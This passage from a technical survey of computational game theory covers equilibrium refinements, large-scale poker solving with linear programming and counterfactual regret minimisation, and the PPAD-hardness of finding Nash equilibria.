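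This tree has an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses L and then S with probability 2/3, and player 2 chooses l with probability 1/3. The payoffs are 4 and 2/3. There are also equilibria in which player 1 chooses R because player 2 threatens to choose l with probability at least 2/3. Player 2 receives 4 in these and never has to carry out the threat. But if player 1 did choose L, the remaining 2 × 2 game would have only one equilibrium, in which player 2 chooses l with probability 1/3. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if it is also an equilibrium in every such part of the tree, so the equilibria with R are not subgame perfect.

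### Playing well after a mistake

Optimal strategies in zero-sum games can also contain poor moves, because the linear program only guarantees the value of the whole game. Koller and Avi Pfeffer noticed the problem in 1997 in their own game-solving software. Suppose player 1 is sure to win $1 against perfect play, and player 2 makes a mistake that lets player 1 win $10,000 at once. A strategy that passes up the $10,000 and wins only the $1 is still optimal.

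*Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) gives an example called Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning. Player 2 hides a penny with heads or tails up, and player 1 wins it by guessing correctly. Before the guess, player 2 may also openly give player 1 a second penny. An optimal player 2 never does, so the value of the game is 1/2. Let g be the probability that player 1 guesses heads after a gift. Player 2 then loses 1 + g on average if the hidden penny shows heads, and 2 − g if it shows tails. Both are more than 1/2 whatever g is, so every g is optimal. Gambit returned g = 1, which guarantees player 1 only one penny after a gift, while g = 1/2 guarantees an average of 3/2.

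Reinhard Selten's 1975 remedy is to assume that players sometimes make mistakes, as if their hands trembled. Every move then has positive probability, so a best reply has to do well everywhere in the tree. The solution is a limit of equilibria of this *perturbed* game as the probability of mistakes shrinks to 0. There are two main ways to build the mistakes into the sequence form.

- Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, require every sequence of k moves to have a weight of at least εᵏ. The limits are *quasi-perfect* equilibria, in which players allow for their opponents' future mistakes but not for their own.
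- Farina and Nicola Gatti, in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games* (2016), require each sequence to have at least ε times the weight of the sequence one move shorter. The limits are *extensive-form perfect* equilibria, in which players allow for their own mistakes too.

A one-player game shows the difference. The player can choose Out and receive 1, or choose In and then receive 1 for a good move G or 0 for a bad move B. Under the second rule, the player makes the bad move with probability ε after choosing In, so Out is better. Under the first rule, the bad move needs a weight of only ε² however often the player chooses In, so both first moves are optimal. Allowing for one's own mistakes can also lead to the use of a weakly dominated strategy, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Jean-François Mertens constructed a two-player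 voting game in which every extensive-form perfect equilibrium uses such a strategy.

The same game shows that one has to divide the weights before taking the limit. Under the second rule, In has weight ε, and In followed by G has weight ε − ε². Both weights tend to 0, so dividing their limits gives 0/0, which does not determine the second move. But their ratio is 1 − ε, which tends to 1, so the player should choose G after In.

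### Solving for vanishing mistakes

Miltersen and Sørensen keep ε as a symbol and compare polynomials in ε, as in the treatment of ties in the Lemke–Howson algorithm. This avoids having to replace ε with a number before solving the linear program, when it is hard to know how small is small enough. The method works with the simplex method for zero-sum trees and with Lemke's method for other trees.

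For zero-sum trees they also proved that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, by calculating a value of ε that is certain to be small enough. Its number of digits is polynomial in the size of the game, but the value is far too small for practical use. For a version of Leduc poker (a small research game) with 5,500 leaves, ε is about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³.

Farina, Gatti and Sandholm gave a faster algorithm in 2018, in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*. It starts with an ordinary equilibrium, then tries ε = 1/10 and halves ε after each failure. Each time, it solves the linear program and tests whether the same basis stays optimal for every smaller positive ε. To do this, it checks that certain quantities don't become negative as ε shrinks. Each is a ratio of polynomials in ε, so its sign near 0 is the sign of the first nonzero coefficient in its power series.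 In the 5,500-leaf game, the algorithm finds a quasi-perfect equilibrium with ε = 1/2560.

The table gives its average running times. Goofspiel is a card game in which players bid for prizes.

| game | leaves | ordinary equilibrium | quasi-perfect | extensive-form perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 5,500 | 0.4 s | 7 s | 1 min |
| Leduc poker, 9 ranks | 32,724 | 4.9 s | 52 s | 23 min |
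| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 13,824 | 1 min | 3.4 min | 2.5 min |

The earlier methods did not finish within six hours on the two larger games. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) points out that the 2018 algorithm can't handle games of realistic size because it doesn't use the structure of the game tree.

### Proper equilibria

Quasi-perfection doesn't rule out g = 1 in the Christmas game, because it allows player 2 to give a penny by mistake more often when the hidden penny shows heads. Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium*, from 1978, also requires players to make worse mistakes much more rarely than less serious ones. If player 1 always guessed heads after a gift, player 2 would lose 2 by giving one with heads up and 1 with tails up. Gifts would then nearly always come with tails up, so player 1 should guess tails. Only g = 1/2 is consistent with Myerson's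 condition.

Miltersen and Sørensen compute proper equilibria of zero-sum trees by solving a series of linear programs. The first finds the value of the game, 1/2 in this example. The next finds moves of player 2 that count as mistakes, here the two gifts, and makes the smallest loss from them as large as possible. The gifts lose player 2 an extra 1/2 + g and 3/2 − g on top of the 1/2 lost anyway, so the smaller loss is largest at g = 1/2, where both are 1. Later rounds treat any remaining mistakes the same way. Since the number of programs and the size of each are at most the size of the tree, the procedure takes polynomial time.

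Proper equilibria can be surprising even in games without hidden information. Suppose player 1 chooses up or down and receives 0 against perfect play either way, but receives 1 if player 2 makes a mistake after up and 2 if player 2 makes a mistake after down. In the proper equilibrium, player 1 chooses up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3, so that player 2 loses an average of 2/3 by either mistake. If player 1 always chose down, player 2 could concentrate on avoiding the mistake there. In every proper equilibrium of tic-tac-toe, the first player opens in the middle square with probability 1/13.

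Myerson's definition compares complete plans. Another version compares single moves at each information set, with all other behaviour fixed, including the player's own later mistakes. In the one-player game above, this version requires Out, while Myerson's also allows In. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, November 2026) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for the single-move version. At an information set with m moves, the weights 1, ε, ε², …, scaled to add up to 1, go to the moves in some order. Each of the m! orders gives a vector of probabilities, and the weighted averages of these vectors form the polytope of permitted probabilities. Each order assigns m weights to m moves, so Ganzfried can describe the polytope with only m² extra variables, as in the assignment problem.

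For general-sum trees, the definition that compares complete plans seems to require sorting exponentially many plans by how much payoff each one loses. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*. If a player has d separate yes-or-no decisions, it is enough to sort the d possible mistakes from least to most harmful and give them probabilities δ, δ², …, δᵈ for a small δ. Some distribution over the 2ᵈ plans has these probabilities and also ranks all the plans correctly, and the algorithm never has to write it down. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this idea for trees to prove that finding a proper equilibrium of a two-player tree is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard when the strategy sets are arbitrary polytopes.

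### Refinements inside larger computations

Programs for large games often compute a rough strategy in advance and, during play, solve the part of the game they have reached in more detail. To keep the new strategy safe, they solve an auxiliary game in which the opponent can either play on or stop and take what a best reply would have earned against the rough strategy. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that it matters which equilibrium of this auxiliary game is chosen.

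In their example, player 1 guesses which side of a coin player 2 has chosen, and wins 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Player 1 can also forfeit and lose 1, which is never sensible. If the rough strategy forfeits half the time, keeping it is an equilibrium of the auxiliary game, because player 2 can stop. Kubíček and colleagues modify the sequence-form linear program so that player 2 plays on with a small positive probability. Forfeiting then lowers player 1's expected payoff, so no solution includes it. In tests on standard benchmark games, refinements of this kind in some cases cut the amount a best-replying opponent could gain by more than half.

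## Solving very large games (2005 onwards)

The linear program for three-card poker has 20 variables, but people play poker with 52 cards and several rounds of betting. Rhode Island hold'em, which researchers invented as a test problem, is between the two in size. Each player gets one private card, then two public cards are dealt one at a time, with a round of betting after each deal. The game tree has about 3.1 billion nodes. In 2005 Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm found optimal strategies for the game with the sequence-form linear program.

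Written out in full, the program has 91,224,226 rows and as many columns, far too many for the solvers of the time. Gilpin and Sandholm shrank it by *lossless abstraction*, which merges situations that differ only in name. For example, before any public card appears, holding the king of hearts is equivalent to holding the king of spades. They proved that every equilibrium of the merged game gives an equilibrium of the original. Merging took less than a second and left 1,237,238 rows and as many columns, with about 50 million nonzero entries. An interior-point solver then solved the smaller program in 7 days and 17 hours, using 25 gigabytes of memory.

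### Memory and abstraction

At 12 bytes each, 50 million entries take up only 0.6 gigabytes. An interior-point method needs much more memory because it solves a linear system in every round, and eliminating variables from that system turns many zeros into nonzero entries. The simplex method avoids this system, but it still stores the whole matrix and may need a great many pivots.

The payoff matrix can have a nonzero entry for every leaf of the tree. Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, has 3.16 · 10¹⁷ states. Storing one 8-byte number per state would take 2.5 million terabytes. In 1997 Koller and Pfeffer wrote that researchers were "nowhere close to being able to solve huge games such as full-scale poker".

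One way to shrink a very large game is to merge situations that are similar but not equivalent. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003), Billings, Burch and colleagues replaced Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁸ states, with models of about 10⁷ states and solved those by linear programming. The solution is an equilibrium of the model, so an opponent in the real game can exploit the differences between the merged situations.

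The *exploitability* of a strategy measures this danger. It is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against a best-replying opponent. Poker researchers state it in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A program that the University of Alberta entered in a 2011 competition used an abstraction and lost only 8 thousandths per hand to a nearly optimal opponent, but its exploitability was 106. Results of matches between programs are therefore weak evidence of how close a strategy is to equilibrium.

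Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský (2018) give abstraction algorithms that provably approach an equilibrium of the original game. The algorithms start with a very coarse model, find where the missing information causes errors, and return that information to the players. In some cases they use only 0.9% of the original game's information sets.

### A saddle point over two polytopes

The other way out is to stop storing the matrix. Let X and Y be the polytopes of the two players' sequence-form strategies. The game is then a *saddle-point problem*:

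max over x in X of min over y in Y of xᵀAy.

The floor of x is the minimum of finitely many linear functions, so it is concave, and the ceiling of y, a maximum of such functions, is convex. Each player therefore has a convex optimisation problem whose objective has kinks where the opponent's best reply changes.

*First-order methods* improve x and y in small steps, using only the products Ay and Aᵀx, which give each sequence's payoff against the opponent's current strategy. A program can calculate these products by walking through the game tree and applying the rules, so it never has to write down A. The difference between the ceiling of y and the floor of x, called the *gap*, measures how far the pair is from equilibrium.

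Simply moving each player towards higher payoffs doesn't work. Suppose player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, both between −2 and 2, and player 2 pays xy to player 1. The solution is x = y = 0. If the players start at (1, 0) and each moves by half the slope of their own payoff, x becomes x + y/2 and y becomes y − x/2 at each step. After four steps, their distance from the solution has grown from 1 to 1.56. They circle around the solution, so one remedy is to average all the points along the way.

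### Counterfactual regret minimisation

In the form of regret matching that David Blackwell's 1956 work suggests, a player compares each action with everything they have done so far. The average of the resulting strategies approaches an equilibrium. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure of the same name, the player instead compares their current strategy with each alternative.

Suppose that in round t, action a would have earned vₜ(a), and the player's mixture earned v̄ₜ on average. The regret for a after T rounds is

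R(a) = (v₁(a) − v̄₁) + (v₂(a) − v̄₂) + … + (v_T(a) − v̄_T).

In the next round the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. If no action has positive regret, all actions are equally likely.

To see why the averages work, let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies in a matrix game after T rounds. Player 1's largest regret, divided by T, is the ceiling of ȳ minus the average payoff. Player 2's is the average payoff minus the floor of x̄. The average payoff cancels when we add them, so the sum equals the gap. If payoffs vary by at most L and a player has k actions, that player's regret is at most L√(kT), so the average regret is at most L√(k/T). With two actions and L = 1, the average regret is at most 0.001 after two million rounds.

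Applying regret matching directly to a game tree would require a regret for every complete plan. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues showed that it is enough to run regret matching separately at each information set, using *counterfactual values* as the payoffs. These weight each outcome by its probability if the player always chose the actions leading to the information set, so that only chance and the opponent determine whether play gets there. The method is called *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR).

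In three-card poker, suppose player 1 holds the 2, passes, and faces a bet. Player 2 always bets with the 3 and bluffs half the time with the 1. Each deal has probability 1/6, and counterfactual values leave out the probability that player 1 passed earlier. Calling therefore has counterfactual value 1/6 · 1/2 · 2 − 1/6 · 2 = −1/6, and passing has −1/12 − 1/6 = −1/4. If player 1 currently calls half the time, the average is −5/24, so the regret for calling rises by 1/24 and the regret for passing falls by 1/24.

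A player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at their information sets. After T rounds, the average regret is therefore at most L·N·√(k/T) for a player with N information sets and at most k actions at each. The average strategy is found by averaging the realisation weights over the rounds, because the payoff is linear in those weights.

CFR stores only a few numbers per information set. Zinkevich and colleagues applied it to an abstraction of limit hold'em with 1.65 · 10¹² states, a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle. They sampled one deal per iteration, so each iteration visited only 18,496 states. After two billion iterations, which took just under two weeks on four processors, the exploitability within the abstraction was 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand.

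### The CFR+ rule

Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, describe a variant called CFR+. Its main change is to reset negative regrets to zero after every round:

Q_T(a) = max(0, Q_{T−1}(a) + v_T(a) − v̄_T),

and the probabilities in the next round are proportional to Q_T. For example, take the matrix game M = (2 0; 1 3) from earlier. Both players start by choosing each action half the time, and player 2 switches to column 1 in round 3.

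| round | player 1 | player 2 | rows earn | regrets | regrets in CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 and 2 | −1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1/2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 and 2 | −3/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1/2 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 and 1 | −1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1/2 |

In round 4, the CFR+ rule plays row 1 with probability 2/3. Ordinary regret matching still plays only row 2, because row 1 has not yet made up for its poor results in the first two rounds. In a long computation, an action may have built up thousands of rounds of negative regret by the time it becomes useful.

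CFR+ also updates the players alternately, gives the strategy from round t a weight of t in the average, and goes through the whole tree in each iteration instead of sampling. Its proven bound still shrinks only like 1/√T, but CFR+ is much faster in practice. On random 1000 × 1000 matrix games, CFR reached an exploitability of 0.001 in 510 iterations and CFR+ in 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 in 331 iterations, while CFR did not reach it in 10,000.

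### Heads-up limit hold'em

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of their 2015 article, reports the largest computation of this kind. Merging equivalent deals reduces the game's 3.19 · 10¹⁴ information sets to 1.38 · 10¹³. Ordinary CFR would need 262 terabytes for the regrets and the average strategy. The team found that the current strategy in CFR+ also converged in practice, so they did not store the average. They rounded the regrets to whole numbers and compressed them by a factor of about 13, which left 10.9 terabytes.

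The team divided the game into 110,565 parts and spread these over a cluster of 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. An iteration took about an hour. After 1,579 iterations, which took 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computing, the exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. No theorem guarantees that the current strategy of CFR+ converges, but the team proved this figure directly by computing best replies to the final strategies.

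The team had decided to count the game as *essentially solved* if a perfect opponent could expect to win less than 1 thousandth of a big blind per hand. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over that lifetime has a standard deviation of about 0.64 thousandths. An opponent who always made the best reply and had an expected advantage of 1 thousandth would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Solution to Simplest Poker Game Is Just the Beginning*, Sandholm, who was not on the team, called it the largest game with hidden information that anyone had essentially solved.

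The best replies also give bounds on the value of the game. The dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average. The strategies are only one approximate equilibrium, and some hands may be played differently in other equilibria.

### Smoothing and PDLP

CFR needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations to guarantee a gap of ε. Yurii Nesterov's *excessive gap technique*, from 2005, needs on the order of 1/ε. It smooths the kinks in the best-reply payoff by subtracting from each player's payoff μ times a penalty that grows as the strategy moves away from an even mixture. Suppose two rows earn 1 and 2. An ordinary best reply plays only the second. With an entropy penalty, the smoothed reply plays it with probability 0.73 when μ = 1 and 0.99995 when μ = 0.1.

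The penalty causes an error proportional to μ. A good gradient method on the smoothed function has a further error on the order of 1/(μT²) after T steps. This second error shrinks as μ grows, because a larger μ makes the function smoother and allows longer steps. If μ is about 1/T, both errors are on the order of 1/T. The excessive gap technique lowers μ gradually.

In *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique* (2018), Kroer, Farina and Sandholm tested the technique on two endgames that the poker program Libratus had faced in its 2017 match against professionals. The larger one has 176 million leaves. To reach a gap of one thousandth of a big blind, CFR+ needed about 800 products with the payoff matrix, and the best version of the excessive gap technique needed about 1,800. CFR+ does much better than its guarantee here, but its progress can slow down later, so the excessive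 gap technique may be preferable for high precision.

A linear program is itself a saddle-point problem:

max over z ≥ 0 of min over w ≥ 0 of cᵀz + wᵀ(b − Mz).

If z breaks a constraint, the minimising player can raise that constraint's multiplier and lower the total without limit. PDLP, a general solver for linear programs that David Applegate and colleagues introduced in 2021, is based on these two steps:

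- z′ = max(0, z + s(c − Mᵀw))
- w′ = max(0, w − s(b − M(2z′ − z)))

Here s is the step size, and the maximum applies to each coordinate. The second step uses 2z′ − z, a guess at where z is heading, which stops the circling. In the example with payoff xy, four steps of this rule with s = 1/2 end at a distance of 0.56 from the solution instead of 1.56. PDLP also rescales the program, adjusts the step sizes and periodically restarts from an average of recent points. With restarts, the number of steps grows only like log(1/ε), but the constant factor depends on the program and can be very large.

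| method | iterations for a gap of ε | main work in each iteration |
|---|---|---|
| CFR and CFR+ | 1/ε² | products with A |
| excessive gap technique | 1/ε | products with A |
| PDLP-type methods with restarts | log(1/ε), times a factor for the program | products with M |
| interior-point methods | log(1/ε) | solving a linear system |

Graphics processors (GPUs) can calculate many parts of a matrix product at once, so they suit these steps. Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang published a GPU version of PDLP in 2023, and NVIDIA's cuOpt includes one. For a game, M contains the payoff matrix. A general solver reads M from memory and doesn't use the rules of the game, so it loses CFR's main advantage unless the matrix is small.

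### Making the payoff matrix sparse

A matrix with many nonzero entries may be the product of matrices with few. In *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) write the payoff matrix as A = Â + UVᵀ. Adding the variables w = Uᵀx to the linear program allows Aᵀx to be replaced with Âᵀx + Vw. The new program has the same solutions, but its size depends on the number of nonzero entries in Â, U and V, not in A.

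Poker shows how much this can save. Suppose 1,000 hands are ranked by strength, and the table W contains 1 where player 1's hand wins, −1 where it loses and 0 for a tie. W has 999,000 nonzero entries, but neighbouring rows differ in only two places, because moving up one rank turns one tie into a win and one loss into a tie. The first row and the differences between neighbouring rows have only 2,997 nonzero entries in total. Using them requires the running totals wᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ + …, the weight of hand i or better, which add 1,999 entries. This makes 4,996 entries in all, about 200 times fewer than in W.

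Zhang and Sandholm use a general search that repeatedly subtracts the product of a column and a row from the payoff matrix to remove as many nonzero entries as possible. Finding the best such product is NP-hard, so the search may not find it. On poker endgames, it reduced the matrix by a factor of 52 to 80.

Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games*, use the fact that the betting options in poker are the same whatever the cards are. The matrix therefore consists of many copies of two small tables, one for hands that end in a fold and one for showdowns, multiplied by numbers that depend on the cards. Together with the row differences, this sparsifies the matrix by a factor of about 200 to 400 in under a second. The general search took from 12 minutes to two and a half hours, or ran out of memory.

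### Comparisons on the same games

Zhang and Sandholm compared methods on a single processor core. The times are in seconds, and "est." marks their estimates for longer runs.

| game | nonzero payoffs | simplex | interior-point | best CFR variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 13 cards | 95,056 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 1,823 |
| Battleship, 4 × 3 | 82,076 | 81 | 1.5 | 4,059 |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 11,136 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 51,857 (est.) |
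| hold'em endgame | 53,585,621 | 295 | over 1,800 | 11,893 (est.) |

The simplex method ran until it found an optimum up to rounding errors, while CFR only had to reduce the gap to 0.0001 of the largest payoff entry, or 0.007 in the hold'em endgame. Linear programming clearly outperformed CFR despite the stricter target, but the CFR program was a general-purpose one. CFR programs written for poker can evaluate all hands together, which reduces the work by a factor of about 1,000.

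The same paper therefore includes a test against a CFR program written for poker. On eight endgames from the last betting round, the simplex method reached gaps of around 10⁻⁷ big blinds. In the same time, CFR reached gaps between 2 and 8 · 10⁻⁴, small enough for the endgames to count as essentially solved. Zhang and Sandholm estimate that a CFR program designed for the last round would be about 20 times faster. On an endgame that starts one round earlier, after 12 minutes each, CFR was more precise than the fastest linear programming method and used less than a tenth of the memory.

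Farina and Sandholm used larger versions of the eight endgames, with all the bet sizes that Libratus considered. They solved the linear programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver, on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

| endgame | nonzero payoffs | sparse form | Gurobi, original matrix | Gurobi, general search | Gurobi, sparse form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 million | 270,000 | 2.6 min | 6.1 min | 7 s |
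| 7 | 51 million | 274,000 | 8.9 min | 2.6 min | 27 s |
| 8 | 96 million | 393,000 | out of memory | numerical error | 2.7 min |
| 4 | 221 million | 776,000 | – | – | 17 min |
| 5 | 479 million | 1.65 million | – | – | 2.6 h |

The sparse matrix also helps CFR. On a laptop GPU, a CFR variant took at most six seconds on each of the eight endgames, including sparsification, to find strategies good enough to play against professionals, meaning an exploitability of 0.1% to 1% of the money already in the pot.

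Spending hours solving a linear program is worthwhile only when someone needs an exact vertex. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm's method for computing trembling-hand equilibria needs one because it starts from an optimal basis. Requiring every probability to be 0 or 1 also turns the linear program into an integer program for finding deterministic strategies. Using the sparse matrix, Farina and Sandholm found deterministic strategies that guarantee at least 98.26% of the value in all eight endgames, though they had to reduce the number of bet sizes in four of them.

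All these endgames are tiny compared with the full game of limit hold'em, and poker is the only widely studied game known to have this repeated structure. The general search found nothing to remove in Battleship or Goofspiel, whose payoff matrices are already sparse. The results therefore don't show which method would perform best on a large game with a dense but irregular matrix.

Hardware affects the ranking too. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrote CFR as a series of matrix operations, one per level of the tree, so that a GPU can process a whole level at once. They compared it on seven games with the versions of CFR in OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games and algorithms, running on an ordinary processor. It was up to 3,413 times faster than the C++ version and up to 18,889 times faster than the Python version. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports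 an 80-fold speed-up from translating the game into a fixed sequence of GPU operations. Such factors depend heavily on the program used for comparison. Kim and Sandholm's version computes the same strategies as ordinary CFR, so it needs the same number of iterations. It also doesn't reduce the memory that CFR needs, so it doesn't necessarily make larger games solvable.

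## The hardness of general Nash equilibria (2005 onwards)

The methods for very large games work only when the players have opposite aims. For general bimatrix games, nobody knows a linear program of polynomial size whose solution gives an equilibrium. There is good reason to think that none exists, because such a program would also let us solve many other problems that look hard. The problems differ depending on whether we insist on a good equilibrium or accept any.

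### Choosing among equilibria

The linear program for correlated equilibria can maximise the total payoff as easily as it finds any solution. But for Nash equilibria, Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a bimatrix game has one in which each player receives at least a given payoff.

A later construction by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm makes the reason easy to see. It starts from a 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some setting of n yes/no variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". A *literal* is a variable or its negation. Each player can name a literal, challenge a variable, challenge a clause, or opt out. The table gives a player's payoff when n is at least 3.

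| choice | against a literal | against a challenge | against opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| name a literal | n − 1, or n − 4 if the two literals contradict each other | n − 4 | 0 |
| challenge a variable | n, or 0 if the literal belongs to that variable | n − 4 | 0 |
| challenge a clause | n, or 0 if the clause contains the literal | n − 4 | 0 |
| opt out | n − 1 | n − 1 | 1 |

If both players opt out, they are in equilibrium and earn 1 each. If some setting satisfies the formula, there is a better equilibrium, in which each player names each of the setting's n true literals with probability 1/n and earns n − 1 on average. A player who instead challenges a variable succeeds with probability 1 − 1/n and also earns n − 1 on average. Challenging a clause earns no more, because each clause contains at least one of the true literals.

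No other kind of equilibrium exists. Unless someone opts out, the two payoffs add up to at most 2(n − 1), and they reach this total only when the players name literals that don't contradict each other. Since opting out guarantees n − 1 against anyone who stays in, both players must earn exactly n − 1. No challenge can earn more than this in equilibrium, so each player must name a literal of every variable with probability 1/n and some literal from every clause, which means that the literals they name satisfy the formula.

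The game therefore has a second equilibrium exactly when the formula has a solution. A polynomial-size linear program for finding the best Nash equilibrium would solve 3-SAT, and with it every problem in NP.

### Why one equilibrium is a different problem

The construction doesn't show that finding *some* equilibrium is hard, since both players opting out is always an equilibrium. Roughgarden explains that NP-hardness is the wrong notion for that task because an equilibrium always exists and is easy to check.

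Suppose a fast method could turn any formula into a game, and any equilibrium of that game into either a satisfying assignment or the verdict that there is none. If a formula had no satisfying assignment, an equilibrium of its game would be a short proof of this, which anyone could check by repeating both conversions and testing the best-response condition. Every "no" answer to an NP problem would then have a short proof, so NP would equal co-NP, which few researchers believe.

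In 1994 Papadimitriou classified search problems that always have a solution by the argument that proves the solution exists. Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues point out in *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* that his classes have complete problems, meaning hardest members to which all the others reduce. The class of all search problems with guaranteed, checkable solutions is not known to have any.

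PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to END-OF-THE-LINE. This problem, like the construction in the PSPACE-completeness proof for Lemke–Howson, has two circuits, S and P, which map each m-bit string to a candidate successor and a candidate predecessor. There is an arrow from u to v if S(u) = v and P(v) = u, so every string has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The string 00…0 has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find any other string with exactly one arrow, in or out.

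With m = 3, the arrows might form the lines 000 → 011 → 101 → 110 and 111 → 010, with no arrows at 001 and 100. The solutions are 110, 111 and 010. The line from 00…0 must end, so there is always a solution, but with m = 100 it could be too long for any computer to follow. Finding the end of that particular line is PSPACE-complete, but END-OF-THE-LINE also accepts either end of any other line.

### From lines to games

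The directed Lemke–Howson paths show that finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game belongs to PPAD. In 2005 Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for games with four players. They converted any instance of END-OF-THE-LINE into a game whose equilibria, even approximate ones, give a solution to that instance.

They first draw each line as a thin tube through a three-dimensional cube and define a continuous function that moves points of the cube slightly. The basic directions of movement are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), and near the borders between regions the function averages them. The average is zero only if all four directions have equal weight. Points outside the tubes move in the last direction, and points inside move in the other three, arranged so that all four directions meet only where a tube begins or ends. The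 function's fixed points therefore lie at the ends of lines, except that the start of the line from 00…0 lies at the wall of the cube and produces none.

The second step builds a game that computes this function. The game has many players with two strategies each, 0 and 1, and a player's probability of choosing 1 represents a number. Small groups of players, called *gadgets*, do the arithmetic. For example, the gadget that adds the numbers represented by players a and b also has an output player c and an intermediate player w.

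- Player w can back the inputs, which earns p_a + p_b on average, or back the output, which earns p_c.
- Player c earns 1 by choosing 1 when w backs the inputs, or by choosing 0 when w backs the output.

If p_c were larger than p_a + p_b, w would back the output, c would choose 0, and p_c would be 0. If p_c were smaller than the sum, w would back the inputs, c would choose 1, and p_c would be 1. So in equilibrium p_c = p_a + p_b, as long as the sum is at most 1. Other gadgets multiply by constants, compare numbers and copy them. A chain of gadgets evaluates S and P, computes where the function moves a point, and copies the result back to the three players who represent the point, so in equilibrium the point equals its image.

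The third step replaces the crowd with a few players who act like lawyers, with the members of the crowd as their clients. Each lawyer picks one client and a strategy for that client. A high-stakes side game, a larger version of matching pennies, forces each lawyer to pick all their clients about equally often. In the addition gadget, the number players affect only the go-betweens and vice versa, so one lawyer can represent the number players and another the go-betweens. This works only if each client's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one other client. A gadget that multiplies two players' numbers violates this condition. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng found that the construction does not need such gadgets, which reduced the number of players to two.

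Finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is *PPAD-complete*. If we could convert any bimatrix game in polynomial time into a linear program whose solution gives an equilibrium, we could solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

With 2ᵐ strings and only three dimensions, the tubes must be exponentially thin, so this version requires exponential precision. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng used a cube of high dimension with few divisions along each side, which requires much less precision. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) states their theorem that finding a 1/r-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for r × r games with payoffs between 0 and 1. It uses this theorem to prove that finding exact correlated equilibria with supports of quadratic size is hard in game trees. Games whose payoffs are all 0 or 1 are equally hard.

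### Approximate equilibria by sampling

The problem becomes easier if the allowed error ε stays fixed, at 0.1 for example, as the game grows. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2003 that an ε-equilibrium with small supports always exists.

Let (x, y) be an equilibrium of an n × n game with payoffs between 0 and 1. Draw k rows independently at random from x and k columns from y, and let x′ and y′ be the frequencies of the strategies drawn. A row's average payoff against y′ is the mean of its payoffs against the k drawn columns, so it is probably close to the row's average payoff against y. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the two differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2).

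Suppose that the payoff of every row and column against the sampled strategy is within ε/2 of its payoff against the original one. Then no row earns more than u + ε/2 against y′. Every row in x′ comes from the support of x, so it earns exactly u against y and at least u − ε/2 against y′. Player 1 can therefore gain at most ε by switching, and the same holds for player 2. The probability that some row's or column's payoff differs by more than ε/2 is at most 4n·e^(−kε²/2), which is below 1 when k exceeds 2 ln(4n)/ε². A suitable pair therefore exists for such k.

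We can find an approximate equilibrium by trying all pairs of lists of k strategies, of which there are at most n²ᵏ. We can also guess only the two supports and find the probabilities with a linear program, because the condition that every row in the support earns within ε of the best row is linear. Either way the time is n^(O(log n/ε²)), which is quasipolynomial for fixed ε. The method is impractical because, with n = 1,000 and ε = 1/2, k is 67 and the number of pairs can reach 10⁴⁰². With ε = 0.1, k is 1,659, more than the number of strategies.

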